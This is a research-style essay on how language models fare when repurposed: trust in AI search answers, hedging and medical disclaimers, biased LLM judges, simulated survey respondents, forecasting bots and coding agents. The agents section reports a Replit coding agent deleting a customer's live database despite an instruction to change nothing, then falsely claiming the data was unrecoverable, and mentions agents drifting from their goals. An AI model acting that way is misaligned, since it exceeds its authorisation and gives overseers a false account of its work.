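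The difference between 8% and 15% may partly reflect the kind of search. Google shows summaries mostly for certain searches, particularly questions, and somebody who types the name of a shop wants a link anyway. Even without a summary, 85% of searches led to no click on a result, so many people were already reading only the results page. The 1% figure is more informative. Hardly anyone opens the cited pages from the summary, although auditors have worked hard to establish whether those pages support the answers. Some users may check the answer another way or already know enough to judge it, but browsing records don't show this.

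*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people said they read sources with how often they clicked on them. The study recruited 404 American crowdworkers to answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine, and logged clicks on the links in its replies. Depending on the version of the engine, participants reported basing 64 to 72% of their answers partly on their own reading of the linked sources, but they had clicked a link for only 31 to 35%. Some of these reports may still have been honest, because participants could count reading the list of links as reading the sources. One wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right. Surveys that ask people whether they check sources probably overstate how often people open them.

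### What readers can tell from an explanation

A user who doesn't open the sources can still judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 participants could do this. They measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed each participant 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation but not its confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

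The table shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance):

| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short quiz questions | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not noticeably better at judging the answers.

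Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this, because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% right. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect better. But a reasonable expectation about average accuracy does not explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

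In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Across the three models, the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may contribute, since raters tend to prefer detailed answers. They also suggest that once a model has selected an answer, it writes whatever text best fits that answer.

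Wording also strongly affected readers' confidence, which fell when explanations began with "I am not sure" and rose when they began with "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, to simulate a model that hedges when it is in doubt. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that users would benefit from a model that hedges this way, which retraining for calibration is supposed to make possible.

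In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, but better-matched wording did not make those choices more accurate. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, so knowing that its answer was doubtful was of limited use to them. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

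### How much "I'm not sure" changes

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases in a simulated trivia task:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

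Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but the large ones are clear. People relied on answers that expressed no level of certainty more often than on answers that said "pretty sure", so they already treat an unhedged answer as fairly authoritative.

Kim and colleagues tested hedging in conditions closer to real use. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. The engine's replies came from Microsoft's Copilot, lightly edited, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the replies were wrong. For some participants, half the replies opened with a hedge, assigned at random and so unrelated to whether the reply was right:

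| Condition | Participants | Agreed with the engine | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |

The group without AI did better than the group with unhedged answers, apparently because it searched more. Participants without AI reported using their own internet search for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for those who saw unhedged answers. When the engine was wrong, participants were right 65% of the time without it and 33% of the time with it. This is the clearest evidence that people treat such answers as testimony, because participants could check the answers and knew how, but mostly didn't once they had one.

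First-person hedges reduced agreement by about six points and raised accuracy by about nine. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, matched wording did not improve people's choices. The results probably differ because participants in this study were free to look things up, and some said that the engine's hedges had led them to check its links or Google.

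An engine that is wrong half the time is a harsh test, however. If people relied on a better engine in the same way, Kim and colleagues' separate accuracy figures for right and wrong replies imply that unhedged answers would help people more than searching alone once the engine was right about 75% of the time. At 90%, users would get about 83% of questions right with the engine and 77% without it. Hedging at random would start to do harm at roughly the same 75% point, because a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3 points when the engine was right and raised it by about 8 when it was wrong. These are rough estimates from eight questions, and the effects behind them are uncertain, but they show why a good engine has to hedge on the answers most likely to be wrong rather than just hedge more often.

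Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, rating their intention to do so at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. One complained that the system was too non-committal to trust. A developer who chose the version people most wanted to use again would have dropped the wording that made participants most accurate.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

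Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models included disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. They put 500 questions based on common searches to models released from 2022 to 2025, asking each question three times. A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated the model's own limits, for example that it was an AI and not qualified to give medical advice.

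| Year of model | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The data support the fall from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate also fell across OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and 0% for GPT-4.5. The four models behind the 2025 figure had rates between 0% and 2.1%.

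Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26 to 69% of images, depending on the type, which would put the average of the four 2025 models near 10% even if the other three gave none.

Even the early disclaimers did not closely match the level of risk. In 2022 they appeared in 81% of replies about mental health but only 0.3% of replies about drug safety and interactions.

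Sharma and colleagues' narrow definition matters because it excluded advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues (2026) counted such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave 227 patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 replies advised the user to consult a professional, with more urgent advice for more urgent cases. The questions also differed from those in Sharma's study, since all of them came from people describing undiagnosed symptoms. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a test on lower back pain, 83% of text answers carried a health disclaimer but only 28% of answers about images did.

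Models' answers largely stopped including a disclaimer about what kind of source people were consulting, but still included referrals to another source. A referral is probably more useful to a worried patient, but unlike the disclaimer, it doesn't make clear that the answer lacks a doctor's authority.

It is less certain that disclaimers ever protected many people. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. The exchanges did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one. A warning also carries little information if it appears regardless of the danger. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological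 Emergencies*, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship with the share that were potentially harmful.

### Earned and misplaced trust

People may trust answer engines more because the engines have become more accurate, and warnings may have faded because there was less to warn about. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Sharma and colleagues found fewer disclaimers in models that interpreted medical images more accurately (a correlation of −0.64), although both could simply have changed with time. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. They judged advice to be accurate 75% of the time when it was and 23% of the time when it wasn't. The researchers judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without a clinician, but people evidently noticed many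 errors in advice on familiar complaints. People did far worse on the exam and quiz questions in Steyvers and colleagues' study, where few had any knowledge of their own.

Growing use does not settle the matter either way. People may use a chatbot because it is quick, and a rise from 7% to 10% in weekly use for news says nothing about whether they believe the right parts. Average trust can also rise in step with accuracy while people become worse at catching the remaining errors. The following figures are invented to illustrate this:

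| | Earlier engine | Later engine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Users rely on right answers | 80% | 95% |
| Users rely on wrong answers | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong answers relied on, per 100 questions | 18 | 9.5 |

Users of the later engine act on about half as many errors, so they have benefited overall from trusting it more. But they no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and are more likely than before to act on a wrong answer when they get one. If the ten wrong answers concern drug doses and the earlier engine's thirty concerned film trivia, the total harm could have grown.

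Researchers would need to know three things about the same answers to separate earned trust from misplaced trust: whether each answer was right, whether the user relied on it, and how much harm an error would have done. Earned trust should be lower on subjects where an engine does badly, and should fall when a worse version replaces a better one. Trust is misplaced if it rises with length and confident wording while accuracy stays the same, as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Companies could test this by varying the wording of answers at random and having experts grade a sample. Outside researchers could learn much of the same from a panel like Pew's if they saved each summary participants saw, had it checked, and asked participants a few days later what they had done with it.

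## Comparison with other changes of use: judges, simulated respondents, forecasters and agents

Besides answering questions, models first trained to predict text now grade other models' answers, stand in for survey respondents, forecast events and carry out tasks with software. Each job needs something different from the model. If objective drift is a general problem, some of these uses should fail in ways that tests of question answering would not reveal.

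### Judging other models' answers

A model acting as a judge typically reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and sometimes as rewards in training, which can pass the judge's biases on to the model being trained. The verdict should depend on the quality of the answers, not on their order, length or author. Neither text prediction nor training in conversation directly teaches a model to judge this way.

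Researchers did test the idea early. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, object that developers still rely on raw agreement, which includes lucky matches. They tested 21 judges and corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

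κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that human experts had judged, raw agreement was 85% but kappa was only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of the drop, because Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third, which would give a kappa of 0.78. Disagreements about ties probably account for much of the rest, since their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties.

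A judge can also be consistent but biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts (a reliability of 0.992). But when they showed every pair in both orders, the answer in one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge.

Judges' preference for long answers has changed over time. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), one GPT-4 model's win rate on an automatic test was 22.9% when its prompt asked for brevity and 64.3% when it asked for detail. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while five judges from 2026 penalized them and sometimes rejected the better answer because it was padded. *Judging the Judges*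 (2026) found both tendencies among judges from different companies.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. They used the models' unedited answers, and a long answer may be more complete or just wordier. A judge that rewards completeness and penalizes padding could therefore show no correlation overall.

Judges may also favour their own text. The usual evidence is that they often vote for their own wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model that fails a question may be too unsure to judge answers to it. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and compared the votes. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39% of the vote on average, only 7 percentage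 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B the difference was 23 points. About half of the earlier results they re-examined lost statistical significance.

The imitation objective is one possible explanation for the remaining self-preference, because a text predictor may favour text to which it assigns high probability, and its own text usually qualifies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing only outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. On programming tasks, judges still favoured their own highly predictable outputs, so predictability is not the whole explanation. The bias was stronger when the judge correctly identified an output as its own.

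A change in the judge's design can bring an old bias back. Typed decision models are mostly language models that developers have retrained to return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of text. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical 2026 judge cost 37 times as much as a typed model. Swapping the order of the two answers hardly affected the 2026 judges, but it affected all eight typed models. The researchers also tried telling the judges that most people preferred the worse answer. Beyond the verdicts that changed when they merely repeated the prompt, this claim changed 6 of every 100 verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 26 and 27 for two typed models built on it. A company that had tested only the original model would have missed this increase.

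### Standing in for survey respondents

To simulate a survey, a researcher describes a person to a model, asks a question and repeats this for many invented people. The answers have to vary as real people's do, but no single answer has to be right. The imitation objective comes close to training for this, because its loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in human text. Tuning then concentrates probability on favoured answers, which helps when a question has one correct answer, such as the name of a capital city, but not when the model is simulating an opinion poll.

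*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) measures the loss of variety in GPT-4o. The researchers had the model answer survey questions as invented people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and repeated every combination of person and question 50 times. In 57% of combinations the model gave the same answer all 50 times. This is a loss of variety even though a real person would also tend to repeat an answer, because each set of six attributes describes a large group whose members disagree.

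The failure extends beyond opinions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model chose 42 in 78% of attempts. To find the source, Jang and colleagues asked successive versions of the open model OLMo 2 to draw answers with stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured the error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated probabilities. The error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training with automatically checked rewards. A base model trained further on code, without instruction tuning, did not get worse.

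Tuned models could still describe a distribution they couldn't reproduce. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly what percentage of Americans would choose each option, the error against real survey results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they added up the answers of simulated people.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared base and tuned models on both tasks, using 59 questions on economic opinion from a Pew survey. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the whole population and six groups:

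| Model | Simulated people, base | Simulated people, tuned | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models matched people better when the models answered as individuals, and tuned models were generally better at estimating the totals. But on this measure the base models' simulated people were hardly more accurate than assuming that people choose equally among the four options, which gives an error of 0.271. They did better on a second measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. Base models also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. A campaign that relied on the tuned models could conclude that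 the country was far more divided than it is.

According to *SimBench* (2025), base models are generally more accurate on questions where people disagree, and tuned models are more accurate where people agree. One would expect this if tuned models mostly give the most common answer.

Researchers have compared simulated respondents with real surveys since at least 2023, with conflicting results. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that this is partly because some studies simulated individuals and others estimated totals. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) set out its predictions before the real answers came in. The simulation ranked questions by their average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71) but bunched the answers together. It predicted that 85% of people would say they walked a few times a week, while 16% of real respondents gave that answer.

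*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) converts a simulator's accuracy into an equivalent number of real respondents. The best simulator was equivalent to 75 people on questions that pollsters ask repeatedly and 28 on questions they had asked only once. Earlier results for the repeated questions may well have been in the training text. If so, simulation works best on the questions researchers least need it for, because they already have survey results.

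### Forecasting

A forecaster needs calibrated probabilities for events that no document has yet recorded. Text prediction rewards calibration about what people write, not about what will happen, and tuning often makes calibration worse, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with exam questions. But forecasting has an advantage over most other uses because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, and the answers cannot have leaked into training.

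The forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments between AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters since 2024. Its score uses the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened, much like the log loss in training but applied to events instead of words. If the professionals gave 70% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question and the bots gave 57%, the bots would score about −21 on it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average score of a team of leading bots against the professionals:

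| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference between the two teams was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that they were equally good. In its report on the spring season, Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score and warned against reading such a result as a true tie. In the summer, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, though their lead was small.

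The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar results on a separate benchmark, which compares AI systems with people with exceptional forecasting records.

These scores test more than calibration, because a forecaster also gains by telling likely events from unlikely ones. They also measure whole systems rather than language models alone. The developer of the bot that won in the spring said it ran several kinds of news research and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus entered simpler bots of its own, which gave one model a fixed prompt and a news summary, and for the first time none of them reached the top ten. Good forecasts from a specialised system therefore don't show that a chatbot's offhand "80% likely" is as reliable.

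Forecasting is the best tested of the four uses. Metaculus began measuring bots when they were clearly worse than professionals, and its main tournament repeats every four months, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Even so, Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now have to find out how far bots' success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the possible conditions occurs.

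### Acting as agents

An agent runs commands, edits files and sends messages. It has to stay within what its user has authorised and report accurately what it did. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing without permission. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, which was wrong, and that it had "panicked". Replit apologised and announced stricter separation of test and live databases. Common tests of programming ability would not have predicted this, because they mostly check whether the finished program works.

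Imitation probably explains the messages better than it explains the deletion. People write that they panicked after making a mistake like this, so a model trained on their writing may give the same explanation whatever caused its action. The false statement about the data resembles other hallucinations. A system that only continued text could not have carried out the deletion, and the messages don't reliably show which part of training led to the command. Giving the model access to the live database was a design decision, and changing that was a more dependable remedy than persuading the model to be careful.

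Imitation may matter more when one agent continues another's work, as in the experiments where agents drifted from their goal after taking over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Text prediction trains a model to continue the patterns in its input, so a record of bad decisions may lead to more of them. The new agent may also have treated the record as evidence of what the user wanted. Researchers could help separate these explanations by adding a note that the earlier decisions broke the user's instructions.

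Researchers had measured agents' drift in simulations by 2025, but it was a customer who discovered that Replit's agent could ignore a direct instruction on a live system. The assumption that a person checks a model's output before it has any effect did not hold in this case.

### The argument for testing at each change of use

The four cases suggest a rule that a change of use should trigger fresh validation. The argument for it has five premises:

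1. A test supports conclusions about the property it measures, under conditions like those of the test.
2. A new use often needs a different property, or the same property under different conditions.
3. Training for the old use does not reliably supply what the new use needs, and may reduce it.
4. Ordinary use often fails to reveal that something is missing.
5. Testing costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

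If all five hold, anyone who puts a model to a new use should test it for what that use requires before people rely on the results.

The results for models used as judges support the claim about the limits of tests. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The survey experiments are the clearest evidence that training can weaken an ability that a new use needs, since OLMo 2 got worse at producing varied answers with every stage of tuning. In forecasting tournaments, by contrast, systems that mostly ran on general-purpose models came close to professional standards. The same tournaments had shown a wide gap a year earlier, and without them nobody could have known when the improvement happened.

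Ordinary use hid the problem with judges and simulated polls, because a biased judge still returns a verdict and a poll without real variety still produces tidy percentages. The deleted database was obvious at once, but testing beforehand matters there too because people noticed the failure too late to prevent it.

The claim about cost is the weakest of the five. Repeating Lukassen and colleagues' tests of judges costs a few dollars per model, while a forecasting tournament takes months and needs paid experts. Dangerous actions by agents may be so rare that thousands of trials would miss them. The argument therefore supports testing in proportion to the possible harm. A shop that uses simulated customers to choose between two slogans can reasonably test less than a hospital that lets an agent edit patients' records.

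### How law and medicine treat new uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a version of this rule. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes "high-risk", the company takes on the legal duties of a provider. These include managing risks, testing accuracy and assessing the system's conformity with the Act. For example, an employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on these duties.

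The rule puts the duty on whoever makes the change, who usually knows most about the new use. But it covers only uses on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, which does not include judging chatbots, simulating a consumer survey or answering general questions. The rule also fits poorly when nobody decides on the change. If millions of people gradually begin to ask a writing assistant about their medicines, the assistant's stated purpose may not have changed. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

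Medicine is more permissive about new uses. US regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but doctors may legally prescribe it for others. The manufacturer generally may not promote an unapproved use, and needs evidence about that use to get it approved. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were for unapproved uses, and that 73% of these had little or no scientific support.

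In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) studied the consequences of unapproved drug uses among patients in Quebec. The rate of adverse events was 54% higher for unapproved uses without strong evidence than for approved uses, but not significantly higher for unapproved uses with strong evidence. Patients who received unapproved treatments may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for, but the result suggests that the danger comes more from the missing evidence than from the change of use itself.

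The comparison with medicine is limited because a doctor who prescribes a drug for an unapproved use has relevant training, can follow the patient and may be liable for mistakes. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually lacks that training and bears the risk alone. This is a reason to expect more from the companies that offer the answers than the law expects from the manufacturer of a drug that doctors prescribe for unapproved uses.

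### Objections

Most products built on a general-purpose model have a specific intended use, even though the model itself does not, so a change of use can be identified for them. A company that sells simulated respondents, for example, can test whether the answers vary as people's do. A change of use is harder to identify in an open chat window, where each message may bring a new use that no developer could have tested in advance. Companies can still watch for large shifts there, such as the growing share of ChatGPT messages from users seeking information, and retest the relevant answers when they see one.

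Testing also lags behind adoption. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested were at most a few weeks old, and newer versions were already appearing. By the time a careful study is published, the models it tested may have been replaced. A standing test partly solves this problem. Metaculus can enter a new model in the next tournament, and developers of judges can rerun published tests overnight. When no test exists yet, a company can limit the harm by starting with uses that are easy to reverse, as Replit could have done by keeping its agent away from live data. Such limits make a product somewhat less convenient, and competitors who skip them may gain customers first.

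The strongest objection is that repurposing produced most of the benefit. Nobody designed text prediction to write programs or forecast elections, and a rule requiring approval for each new use might have kept people from discovering these abilities. Nobody has measured what share of the benefit came from unplanned uses, but it is surely large. But the argument above is about when to rely on a model, and it leaves people free to experiment. Metaculus let anyone enter a bot while bots were still losing badly, and the tournaments produced the evidence that now justifies using their forecasts.

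Testing can also make a new use more valuable. Comparing simulated respondents with real surveys showed that asking directly for the distribution of answers halves the error and takes one question instead of a hundred. Without that comparison, researchers would have had no reason to prefer the direct method.

### Questions for the next change of use

- **What does the new use need, and does the test measure exactly that?** Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly while favouring answers for their position.
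- **Has tuning removed something that the base model could do?** Base models simulated individual survey answers better than their tuned versions in all three pairs that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested.
- **Would a different request make better use of what the model has learned?** GPT-4o estimated the spread of opinion far more accurately than it acted it out.
- **Does the evidence cover this version and this format?** Two typed judges were over four times as easily swayed by a claimed majority as the model underneath them.
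- **Could the answers have been in the training text?** The best simulator was worth 75 respondents on recurring poll questions but 28 on new ones, whereas forecasting tournaments use events that have not happened yet.
- **What can the system do before anyone notices a mistake, and can they undo it?** Replit separated live databases from test ones only after its agent had deleted a customer's data.
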